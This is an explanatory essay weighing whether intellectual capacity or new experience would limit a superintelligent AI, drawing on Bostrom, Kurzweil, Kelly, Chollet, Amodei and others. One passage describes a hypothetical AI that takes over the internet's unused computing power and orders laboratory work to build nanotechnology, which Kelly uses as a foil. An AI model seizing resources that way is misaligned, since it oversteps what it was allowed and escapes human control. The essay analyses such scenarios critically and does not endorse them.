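# Is intellectual capacity or experience the main limit on superintelligent AI?

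## What do "intellectual capacity", "experience" and "binding constraint" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine intelligence that would outdo people at nearly every form of mental work. Writers who take the idea seriously disagree about what would limit such a machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil think progress is limited mainly by intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the website Edge, Bostrom (2009) called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilization. Kurzweil sees AI as a cure for every human problem, according to Edward Moore Geist (2015), who criticizes this view in *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?* Another critic, the technology writer Kevin Kelly, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In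 *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a post on his blog The Technium, he replied that a cure for cancer also takes experiments, data and calendar time. A machine that thinks well enough could solve most problems soon after someone switches it on if Bostrom and Kurzweil are right, but would spend much of its time waiting for results if Kelly and Geist are.

### Power, capacity and knowledge

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* is more concrete, describing an intellect that would far outstrip the ablest people in almost every field, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. A chess program meets neither definition, however well it plays. Both definitions describe what the machine can do and leave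 open whether it gained that ability by reasoning or by long practice.

Computational power is the number of operations a machine can perform in a given time. Intellectual capacity is the ability to reason, learn and find solutions, and it depends on both computational power and the methods that use it. A clerk who adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one performs 999 additions, and more computational power would let him finish sooner. Someone with a better method notices that the numbers form 500 pairs that each sum to 1,001, and needs only one multiplication. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom distinguished power from method, writing that an artificial neuron could be up to a million times as fast as a biological one, but that better architectures and learning algorithms, though harder to predict, might matter even more.

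Knowledge is what a mind already has to work with, whether it came from observation, teaching or deduction. Psychologists make a similar distinction within human intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). "Fluid" intelligence is a general ability to deal with new problems, and "crystallized" intelligence is the knowledge and abilities a person has built up. An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but less crystallized intelligence, because of having less life experience.

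Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. In 2009, Bostrom used the word broadly to include creativity, social intuition and wisdom, though most people would say that wisdom comes with experience. Kelly means something close to IQ, so he can list creativity and imagination among the other things a problem-solver needs. If they agreed on whether creativity counts as intelligence, that part of the disagreement would go away. The rest is about data, experiments and practice, which neither of them would call intelligence.

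### Recorded experience, new experience and tacit knowledge

Experience is information or skill that someone gains by observing the world or acting in it. A better mind helps more with gaining some forms of experience than others, and baking bread in an unfamiliar kitchen involves every form.

Recorded experience is what other people have already found out and written down, such as the quantities, oven temperature and forty-minute baking time in the cookbook. Texts, data sets and laboratory archives hold a great deal of it, and a machine that reads and reasons quickly can exploit it quickly. New experience is what someone must still gain through fresh observation, experiment or practice. For example, the baker can't learn from the cookbook that her particular oven burns everything at the back. She has to bake a loaf to find out, which takes forty minutes however intelligent she is.

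A practised baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough but cannot fully explain the feeling to a beginner, who has to knead a lot of dough to acquire it. Practical skill that its holders cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. It is hard to classify because somebody already has it, but it isn't in any book. People can acquire it more or less only through practice. Machines may have a shortcut. Bostrom pointed out that artificial intellects are easy to copy and that each copy can start with everything its predecessors knew. A skill that one system has learned would therefore pass to the others without anybody having to describe it, although the first system would still have to learn it somehow.

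### Two definitions of intelligence that include experience

Under the best-known formal definitions of intelligence, intellectual capacity and experience cannot be contrasted quite as cleanly as a clever novice and a dull veteran.

Legg and Hutter examined more than 70 definitions, by the count of *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and condensed what they had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent (a person, an animal, a program) takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent does not know beforehand which environment it is in. Its intelligence is

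Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, provided the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each additional bit halves that environment's weight and simple environments count for most.

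Experience enters through the reward. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. But if each coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in only 32 per cent, so she should guess two. With no other source of information about the coins, she can learn this only by watching them fall. A more intelligent player notices the bias in fewer rounds, but she still needs to see some.

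The same holds for AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on this measure. AIXI is a mathematical idealization that Hutter devised and that no real computer could run. It weighs every environment it might be in against the whole history of what it has seen and done, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved that it converges on the best possible performance wherever a general agent can, but even with perfect reasoning and unlimited computation, it may start out badly and improve as observations come in.

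Legg and Hutter write that the ability to deal with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, not intelligence. They add that solving it in the very long run may also take little intelligence, because blindly trying a vast number of options can eventually succeed. They place intelligence between these extremes, in how fast an agent learns and adapts. Their measure accordingly does not account for how much computation an agent uses, but it does reflect how quickly the agent learns from data. This second property, how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, is called sample efficiency.

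The AI researcher François Chollet put sample efficiency at the centre. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected that developers can "buy" high skill at any one task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. For each task, his formula comes down to

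intelligence = (skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

with an average over all the tasks in question. Priors are the relevant information that the system has at the start. Generalization difficulty is high when the situations in the final test differ a lot from those in training. Experience has an exact meaning here. Take the shortest program that solves the task, and ask how much of it is still missing given everything in the learner's present state; then ask again once the latest data have arrived. The drop is the experience that the learner gained at that step. Noise adds nothing, and neither does information that the learner has already absorbed. A tenth loaf baked in the same oven at the same setting would scarcely count.

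In an invented example, two learners reach the same skill at the same task, both starting with priors of 0.2. One needs 0.3 units of experience and the other 0.8, so the denominators are 0.5 and 1.0, and the first learner is twice as intelligent on this task. The formula can be rearranged so that skill equals intelligence multiplied by the sum of priors and experience, divided by generalization difficulty. Each factor in this product raises the value of the other, and skill is zero if either factor is zero, so capacity and experience are complements. They are also partial substitutes, because a more intelligent learner needs less experience to reach a given skill. Only evidence can show how much less it needs in a real science or trade.

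A definition cannot settle a dispute about the world, and Chollet presents his as a useful tool, not the one true definition. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all possible minds, and would measure AI against tasks that matter to people. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) questions whether so broad a notion reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. Still, the two definitions have enough in common to change the question. A problem-solver needs both capacity and experience, so we should ask which is in short supply rather than which matters.

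### Binding constraints

A limit is the binding constraint if easing it would speed up progress while easing the others would change little. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good, so planes are the binding constraint. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes that people start thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

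In a hypothetical ten-year drug programme, researchers spend four years thinking (choosing a target, designing molecules, interpreting results) and six waiting for trials to finish. The thinking and waiting never overlap, and halving the number of trials would halve the wait.

| Change | Thinking | Trials | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Thinking twice as fast | 2 years | 6 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
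| Thinking a million times faster | 2 minutes | 6 years | about 6 years | 1.7 |
| Half the trials, thinking as before | 4 years | 3 years | 7 years | 1.4 |
| Thinking a million times faster and half the trials | 2 minutes | 3 years | about 3 years | 3.3 |

A million-fold gain in the speed of thought makes the programme less than twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster, which can never exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). Here *p* is 0.4, so the maximum speedup is 1.67. In a programme with nine years of thinking and one of trials, the maximum would be 10. The possible gain therefore depends heavily on the share of time spent thinking, which varies between fields.

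Bostrom's distinction between faster and better thinking matters in the last row. Faster thinking alone cannot shorten a trial, but a better idea might make some trials unnecessary, for instance by identifying in advance the drugs that would have failed. Waiting for trials is the binding constraint in the third row, and intellectual capacity has loosened it in the fifth. The example assumes that better thinking can halve the trials, and much of the argument between the two camps is about assumptions like this. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects intelligence to become a way around them over time, for example through laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He also thinks that a project such as a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

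Some things that thinking cannot speed up are not experience. Amodei lists five things that limit intelligence or complement it: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints that people and their laws impose, and the laws of physics. Kelly's objection mainly concerns the first two. If one of the six trial years in the example is spent on paperwork, that year limits progress, but it isn't evidence either way about whether a machine needs experience.

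### Building a superintelligence and using one

Discussions often treat two questions as one: what limits the building of a superintelligence, and what limits the things it could do once it existed. Bostrom answers both within a few lines of a 2009 essay. He describes an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems, which in one scenario reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours. He also predicts that the superintelligence could quickly develop advanced molecular manufacturing, medical nanotechnology, weapons of all kinds and much else. Someone can accept either claim and deny the other, because the first is about AI research, where experiments are programs that run on computers, and the second is about chemistry, medicine and engineering, where an experiment may involve a patient or a factory.

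Amodei comes close to doing so. In a footnote quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that AI would continue to get smarter quickly, but that factors other than intelligence would eventually limit its effect. One commenter disagreed about the effect, and could not see how anyone becomes confident, for most of the bottlenecks on Amodei's list, that there is no way to speed them up or get round them. The opposite combination is also possible. AI research might be slow, because testing ideas on large models takes so much computing time, and the finished system might still do a lot in its first month with what people have already written down.

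## What do Bostrom and Kurzweil claim?

In his 2009 essay for Edge, Bostrom argued that people dominate the Earth because of their brains rather than strong muscles or sharp teeth, and that every invention and scientific theory has had to pass through a human mind. Unlike the speed of light, brain power can grow. If brain power is what holds civilization back, more of it should speed up nearly everything.

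This shows that invention needs intelligence, which nobody disputes. It is weaker evidence that intelligence is the main limit, because most inventions also had to be built and tested. Bostrom's "arguably" leaves room for this objection.

Bostrom was less guarded in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He thought the first superintelligence would probably soon develop any technology people could already foresee, including ways to end ageing and disease. He found it hard to think of a problem that it could not "either solve or at least help us solve". The words "at least help" make this a much weaker claim, since something can help with a problem without being able to solve it. When he lists things a superintelligence could eliminate, such as disease and poverty, he assumes it already has advanced nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. He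 expects the superintelligence to develop this machinery itself, but doesn't estimate how many experiments that would take.

### More than raw computation

In his late-1990s paper, Bostrom wrote that building a superintelligence by imitating the brain would take the right learning rules, a suitable initial architecture and a rich supply of sensory input, as well as powerful hardware. He estimated that matching a person would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and thought the architecture was a more serious problem than the sensory input.

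Bostrom listed experience as a requirement from the beginning, but he thought it would be easy to provide. Cameras, microphones and touch sensors would supply the input, and robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let the machine act on its surroundings. It could then learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects.

Bostrom's reasons for optimism about the architecture make experience more important. Researchers had rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, which then became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He inferred that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device, and that most of its adult specialization comes from self-organization and perception rather than detailed genetic instructions. Engineers would therefore have less to design because the machine would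 have to learn more for itself.

The size of whale brains gives Bostrom another reason to look beyond raw power. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, which reprints a passage from his 2014 book, puts the human brain at a fifth of the size of a sperm whale's. Elsewhere in the book, he attributes much of human achievement to specific features of human brain architecture.

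### Faster, more numerous and better minds

The same book distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A need for new experience would hold back each of them to a different degree.

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. In a passage that the blogger Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, Bostrom says such a mind would see a friend's dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for hours, leaving time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But if the mind had to wait twelve hours for a cell culture to grow in a laboratory, the wait would last almost fourteen years of its own time.

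Bostrom recognizes the difficulty. As Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, summarizes him, the mind might cope partly by being very tiny or by living in a virtual world. He reasons that a fast mind would prefer digital objects to physical ones, and that very small limbs can move faster than large ones. Small limbs would help with assembling things but not with the cell culture, because the size of the tools doesn't affect how fast cells divide.

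A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with today's communications technology and a million times today's population. If one person in 10 billion is a genius like Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, and he expects new ideas to appear very quickly.

Members of Grace's reading group doubted that scientific output would grow in proportion to the number of researchers. One had counted entries in four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. That is weak evidence, because people who compile such lists may choose roughly the same number of advances from each period, however much science was done. Another member had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The first experiment, which won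 a Nobel prize, needed some graphene, a surface to put it on and a few wires. A publishable experiment some years later required stacking flawless sheets of graphene and boron nitride, placing wires very precisely and then destroying the surface underneath. If that is typical, new experience becomes harder to get as a field matures, and a shortage of equipment would soon hold back 700,000 Einsteins.

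Digital minds could also pool what they learn. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom describes a billion copies of a program that periodically synchronize their databases, so that each copy knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. Together, the copies would gain a billion hours of experience every hour, or about 114,000 years. This would remove much of the shortage of experience where many copies can gather it at the same time, for instance by driving cars or answering customers. It would not speed up a result that takes five years to appear. Bostrom adds that sharing memories requires a common format, which the first whole brain emulations (computer models of particular brains) would lack.

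Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a mind that is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, by a gap as large as the one between people and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. He expects such a mind to solve problems whose parts are too interdependent for any crowd of ordinary thinkers to solve piece by piece. Of the three forms of superintelligence, quality could do the most to reduce the need for experiments, but he can say the least about it. He calls the concept somewhat murky because nobody has met a mind above the human range.

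### How hard would a machine be to improve?

To estimate how quickly a roughly human-level machine would become superintelligent, Bostrom uses a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further improvement takes. It can change along the way, as in a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges are easy, the middle is hard and the last pieces are easy again. Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative, because nobody has specified units for intelligence or effort.

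An example with made-up units illustrates how much growth depends on recalcitrance, the denominator. Suppose that a machine starts with an intelligence of 100 and does all the work of improving itself, so that effort equals intelligence, and that recalcitrance starts at 2. The machine gains 100 / 2 = 50 points in the first year. If recalcitrance stays at 2, the gains grow every year and the machine reaches about 759 after five years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine gains a steady 50 points a year and reaches 350. If it rises with the square of intelligence, the gains shrink every year and the machine reaches only about 256. A need for new experience would raise recalcitrance if each improvement took a longer experiment than the one before.

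Bostrom expects the difficulty of improving an AI to be low at the critical point. He admits that the difficulty of improving the algorithms is hard to predict, though it could be very low if a single missing insight had been holding everything back. More hardware, however, can be bought. He estimates that a million dollars could buy thousands of times more computing power for a program that runs on one personal computer. He also expects effort to increase, first because success attracts money and researchers, and later because the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, a point he calls the crossover. He concludes that a takeoff will probably take between minutes and years, not decades.

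Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, restated this argument in ten steps and said that she did not think it held. She found the most controversial step to be the assumption that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or soon lead to the crossover. In her example, if Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches and the company makes searching 10 per cent faster, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Such feedback is small unless a project produces most of its own inputs. Grace placed Kelly's objection, that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes, at the same step.

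### The unread library

Bostrom's most direct answer to a shortage of experience is that people have already written so much of it down. He asks readers to imagine a successor to TextRunner, a University of Washington program that extracted facts from 500 million web pages. The successor understands text as well as a ten-year-old and reads about as fast as TextRunner. It knows much less than an adult but thinks much faster and has a far better memory, so he rates it as perhaps roughly human-equivalent overall. Within a few weeks it has mastered the Library of Congress and is at least weakly superintelligent. Bostrom calls this stock of ready-made but unread material a "content overhang".

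Grace asked why a machine that could read that fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. She made the same point about hardware, arguing that if extra computers are cheap and useful, developers will have bought them long before the machine reaches human level. She added that an overhang of unread text or unused hardware can give only a single boost, because the machine can start using it only once.

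The development of language models proved her right about the order of events. Developers train these models to predict the next fragment of text in enormous collections of web pages, books and other writing, and the models learn to read by doing so. Nobody first built a machine with the comprehension of a ten-year-old and then gave it large amounts of text to read. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 300 billion fragments.

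Part of Bostrom's point still holds, however. One member of the group replied that a machine with more speed and knowledge than any person, lacking only quality of thought, will be superhuman overall as soon as its thinking reaches human quality. Language models fit this description fairly well, because they knew a wider range of facts than any individual long before they could reason reliably. A machine that has read the library and merely equals people at reasoning can therefore be expected to outperform them at much else, though the library is a poor reason to expect a sudden jump. The library also provides only recorded experience. Another member objected that reading produces theoretical knowledge, and that any educator knows real learning comes from practice, setbacks and reflection.

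### Kurzweil's faith in ideas

Kurzweil (2005) arrives at a similar position from his life as an inventor. In *The Power of Ideas*, the prologue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls the Tom Swift Jr. novels of his childhood, in which the hero gets into terrible trouble, retreats to his basement laboratory and thinks of a way out. Kurzweil still believes the novels' moral that for any problem in business, health, relationships, science or society, there is an idea that will overcome it. He believes that people can find that idea and then need to implement it.

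No experiment could refute the belief that such an idea always exists, because a failed search doesn't prove that there was nothing to find. Kurzweil and Kelly disagree about whether thinking is enough to find it. Tom Swift's basement was a laboratory, which may suggest that he needed experiments as well as thought. Kurzweil gives implementation only one sentence, although it includes clinical trials, factories and all the other work that takes time.

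Kurzweil also argues that powerful ideas tend to be short. The principles behind a speech-recognition program fit on a few pages of formulas, he writes, and the genetic difference between chimpanzees and humans comes to only a few hundred thousand bytes. Short ideas can still be hard to find, just as someone who doesn't know the short combination to a safe may have to try a great many numbers. He also learned from his own career that timing is a limit. Most inventions fail, he says, because their timing is wrong, not because the research department can't get them to work. An inventor has to wait for the supporting technologies and the market.

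Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" states that technology, like biological evolution, progresses exponentially. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he complains that even sophisticated commentators assume the current pace of change will continue. If a computer doubles in power every two years, it is 1,024 times as powerful after twenty years, but someone who expects the gain from the first two years to repeat every two years will predict that it is only 11 times as powerful. Kurzweil reports at least "double exponential" growth, in which the doubling time itself shrinks, and finds exponential trends in computation, communication, brain scanning and several parts of biotechnology.

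The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points that fitted his curves. Kurzweil replied in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* that the trend gets clearer as he adds more points. He describes the trend as a cascade of S-curves, in which each technology improves quickly and then levels off while another takes over. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he ties exponential growth to measures of the power of information technologies, such as capacity, bandwidth and performance for a given price.

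If Kurzweil is right about computing, progress can be exponential even when it requires experience, because engineers were running experiments and building factories throughout. Medicine may not progress the same way, because calculation is only part of the search for a cure.

*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. To illustrate the speed, his book imagines a thousand scientists who are a thousand times as intelligent as today's, think a thousand times as fast, and work on improving their own minds. Once they think a million times as fast as people, he expects an hour to bring a century of progress. A million hours is about 114 years, so the arithmetic works if progress speeds up as much as thought does. But that assumes a similar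 speedup in the hours researchers now spend waiting for something to grow, cool or be delivered.

### The exchange with Paul Allen

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's forecast in an article for MIT Technology Review. They argued that better hardware would not be enough because human-level AI also needs software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating brains, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. They argued that understanding the brain in time for Kurzweil's forecast would require science to speed up massively, and that neuroscientists had only begun to understand it.

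Allen and Greaves called the obstacle a "complexity brake". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because the programmer also needs to know how all the parts function together. Somebody has to study birds in the air to find that out, so the brake is partly a shortage of new experience.

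Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered Allen's complexity brake mainly by arguing that the brain cannot contain more design information than the genome that specifies it, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that engineers must design every circuit separately. But an adult brain also holds decades of learning, and none of that is in the genome. The less the genome specifies, the more the brain has to get from experience, as in Bostrom's argument from the ferrets.

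Kurzweil also cited Watson, the IBM program that beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, although it understood language less well than a person does. Press and Appearances' *AI systems will prove useful long before they become self aware* (2014) quotes him crediting the win to the speed and reliability of computer memory. Watson is a good example of how well a program with mediocre reading ability can perform when it has a very large store of recorded experience, at least on questions with known answers.

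Since then, AI developers have mostly trained systems on large bodies of data without relying on a detailed account of how the brain works. The complexity brake on neuroscience therefore did not hold AI back as Allen and Greaves expected, and AI did not have to wait for the reverse-engineering of the brain, in which Kurzweil had placed much of his hope.

Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still relies on the law of accelerating returns. In an essay for The Economist the same year, he predicted that simulations would eventually replace clinical trials, but wrote that accurate simulations of larger biological systems would need much more laboratory research. Like Bostrom, he does not think that computation alone is enough.

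### The argument they share

Neither man sets out his case as a list of premises, but their writings support a common argument.

| Premise | Bostrom's support | Kurzweil's support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intelligence made humans dominant. | People have better brains than other animals, not better muscles or teeth. | A small genetic difference from chimpanzees gave people technology. |
| 2. A lack of intelligence is the main limit on progress. | Brain power is "arguably" the chief limit. | The right idea can overcome any problem, though inventions also depend on timing. |
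| 3. Machines can become far more intelligent than people. | They can have faster parts, better methods and shared memories. | Computing improves exponentially, and people can learn how the brain works and improve on it. |
| 4. Machines that match people will soon far surpass them. | Effort will rise, and recalcitrance will probably be low. | Fast minds will redesign themselves to be faster still. |
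| 5. Such machines could find solutions to most problems. | It is hard to think of a problem that they could not at least help with. | An idea exists for every problem, and we can find it. |
| 6. They could put the solutions into practice quickly. | They would develop nanotechnology and use it. | Simulations will replace slow trials, after more laboratory research. |

If all six are true, a superintelligence would quickly solve most problems.

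Human dominance supports a general rule about intelligence less strongly than it seems to. Grace's *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who pointed out that a much larger growth in brain size and complexity came before humans appeared, and brought no comparable gain in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to people as an elephant is to a mouse, not as a person is to a mouse. A member of the reading group asked why general intelligence should get the credit, when better ways of storing and passing on information might explain human success just as well. Another noted that changes in human intelligence cannot account for the enormous rise in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years. On this view, accumulated experience explains much of the success that Bostrom attributes to brains. Bostrom reasonably answers that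 digital minds would also be far better than people at storing and sharing what they know.

The premise that a superintelligence could put its solutions into practice quickly has the least support. Bostrom relies largely on a technology that the superintelligence would first have to invent. Kurzweil relies on simulations that do not yet exist and on laboratory work that he does not expect thinking to replace. Even if they are right about everything else, they could be wrong about how soon a superintelligence would cure a disease.

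## Why do critics say that experience is decisive?

Kevin Kelly objects to the assumption that a superintelligence could put its ideas into practice quickly. He grants that engineers can build a machine as smart as a person, and probably a smarter one. In *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on The Technium, he imagines that such a machine appears on Kurzweil's 97th birthday in February 2045, and says that "not much" would happen the next day. Other critics think that a lack of experience would get in the way of building a superintelligence at all.

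### Missing data and calendar time

Kelly was answering a scenario that leaves no time for anything to go wrong. In it, an AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, works out protein folding in a few more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that, when mixed, assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology.

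Kelly thinks science needs new data as well as intelligence. Nobody knows how cells age, and he doesn't believe the published literature contains the answer, so a machine could read and think about every paper without finding it. Somebody has to collect the missing data, and experiments on cells can go only as fast as the biological processes they study. Similarly, even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, they would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly doesn't think simulation avoids the delay, since someone still has to check the simulated cell against a real one, at the real one's speed. He expects a superintelligence to speed science up, but he doesn't expect instant discoveries in its first day, or even its first year.

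*Think Twice* (2013), a long blog reply to Kelly, begins by noting how often people have failed to use what they already had. The Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make hot-air balloons, but the first recorded flight came in 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used one to discover cells until the seventeenth century. If a sharper mind would have put the pieces together sooner, today's journals may also contain discoveries that nobody has noticed.

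They may, but the examples benefit from hindsight. We remember the ideas that worked and forget the equally plausible ones that people had to try before finding out they were useless. The same post describes a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which takes about 168 bits to specify. But the participants had seen Napoleon before, so they only had to match the picture to a face they remembered. They could not have learned what a stranger looked like from it.

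The reply is more convincing about speed, because researchers can run experiments faster, run many at once, make them smaller, and choose them better. One robotic system tests 1,536 compounds per cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. A very intelligent scientist might also learn as much from ten experiments as a less intelligent one learns from a thousand.

How much this helps depends on how many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Suppose finding a treatment for ageing takes ten three-year rounds of experiments on mice, and nobody can plan a round until the previous one ends. The work then takes thirty years. Testing a thousand drugs at once makes each round more informative but no shorter. If better planning reduces the ten rounds to three, the total falls to nine years. A blood test that showed after three months whether a drug was working would reduce it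 to nine months, but researchers would first have to follow a group of mice to the end of their lives to find out whether the test can be trusted.

*Think Twice* accepts that physical experiments will have to verify any model, so the two sides disagree about how many rounds of experiments a very good mind would need. Nobody knows how many ageing would require. Kelly's forecast for the first day seems likely to be right, but it doesn't follow that the Singularity will keep retreating and never arrive, as he also predicts.

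### Knowledge and inference

Geist writes mostly about building a superintelligence. In his review of Bostrom's book, he uses the history of AI to argue that the problem with earlier programs was not poor reasoning.

His first case is the General Problem Solver, which Herbert Simon and Allen Newell developed in the late 1950s. The program compared its present state with its goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. A traveller reasoning this way would see that the main difference between home and a distant city is distance, choose a flight to reduce it, and then face the smaller problem of getting to the airport. The program could solve any puzzle fully specified in symbols. But most practical problems were hard because nobody had fully specified them, and by 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott was calling the General Problem Solver "a particularly stupid program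 for solving puzzles".

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford wrote in the 1970s that AI researchers had concentrated on clever methods of inference but found that almost any method would do, because "the power resides in the knowledge". Researchers then began writing knowledge about particular subjects into their programs. Geist concludes that a machine could not become superintelligent by refining its inference algorithms.

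The most impressive of these programs was Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, which could change its own concepts and even its rules for discovering new rules. Lenat entered it in a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. He had never played the game or seen it played, so he gave EURISKO only the rules, and it invented fleets and tested them in simulated battles. At the 1981 national tournament, experienced players laughed at its odd fleet and then lost to it. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a completely different strategy. But most of EURISKO's ideas were stupid, and it could identify those only by exhaustive testing. Lenat had to weed out hopeless lines of investigation, and he gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

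This history applies only partly to machines that learn. Feigenbaum was comparing methods of inference in programs whose knowledge came from people. In a learning system, the method also determines how much knowledge the machine gets from its data, so it is no longer true that almost any method will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives Go as an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Google DeepMind's AlphaGo started from a vast collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero, which had a simpler design and used no human games, became far better than any person after playing against itself for three days.

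AlphaGo Zero's strength still came from its knowledge, as Feigenbaum would have expected, but nobody had to supply that knowledge. The program gained experience from millions of games in three days because Go can be played entirely inside a computer, where the rules determine who has won. The same was true of EURISKO's battles. Biologists cannot produce experience this way because there is no complete set of rules for how a living cell behaves.

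Geist knew in 2015 that neural networks had learned to play Atari video games on their own, but he objected that they did not yet reason as EURISKO did. That is no longer a good objection, because neural networks now write programs and prove theorems. He also doubted that a superintelligence could solve protein folding without laboratory work. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted protein shapes very accurately, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

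Geist's remaining argument is about computation. By the end of the 1980s, mathematicians had shown that answering a simple question from a store of knowledge could take exponentially long in the worst case. If each additional fact doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more facts in the same time. These limits on reasoning are a reason to doubt that superintelligence will come easily, but they don't make experience more important. They apply to people too, and Geist notes that people get by with fallible rules of thumb.

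### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticizing AI in the 1960s and is best known for *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), thought that much of human intelligence is tacit knowledge, like a baker's feel for dough. Memorizing more rules does not turn a learner driver into an experienced one, because it takes judgement to know when a rule applies, and a rule for applying rules needs judgement too. Dreyfus believed that people acquire this judgement by having bodies, needs and a place in a society, none of which a computer program had.

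Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his day, which coped badly with anything their designers had not anticipated. Neural networks got around this difficulty by learning from examples, so they can recognize faces even though their programmers cannot put that skill into words. Dreyfus later acknowledged that such networks escaped part of his criticism, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do without bodies and needs like ours. Language models have since acquired a great deal of everyday common sense from text, without having bodies. His claim that skill comes from experience and not from explicit rules has held up. But he was too strict about whose experience it had to be, since a machine can learn much from what people have written about theirs.

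The argument that experience is decisive is still persuasive for skills that AI cannot learn from written text. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor give a recent version in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. Both improve in a loop, with better systems gathering better experience to learn from. AlphaZero completed its loop in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a car that practises on public roads can kill someone. Developers could increase driving only as fast as safety allowed.

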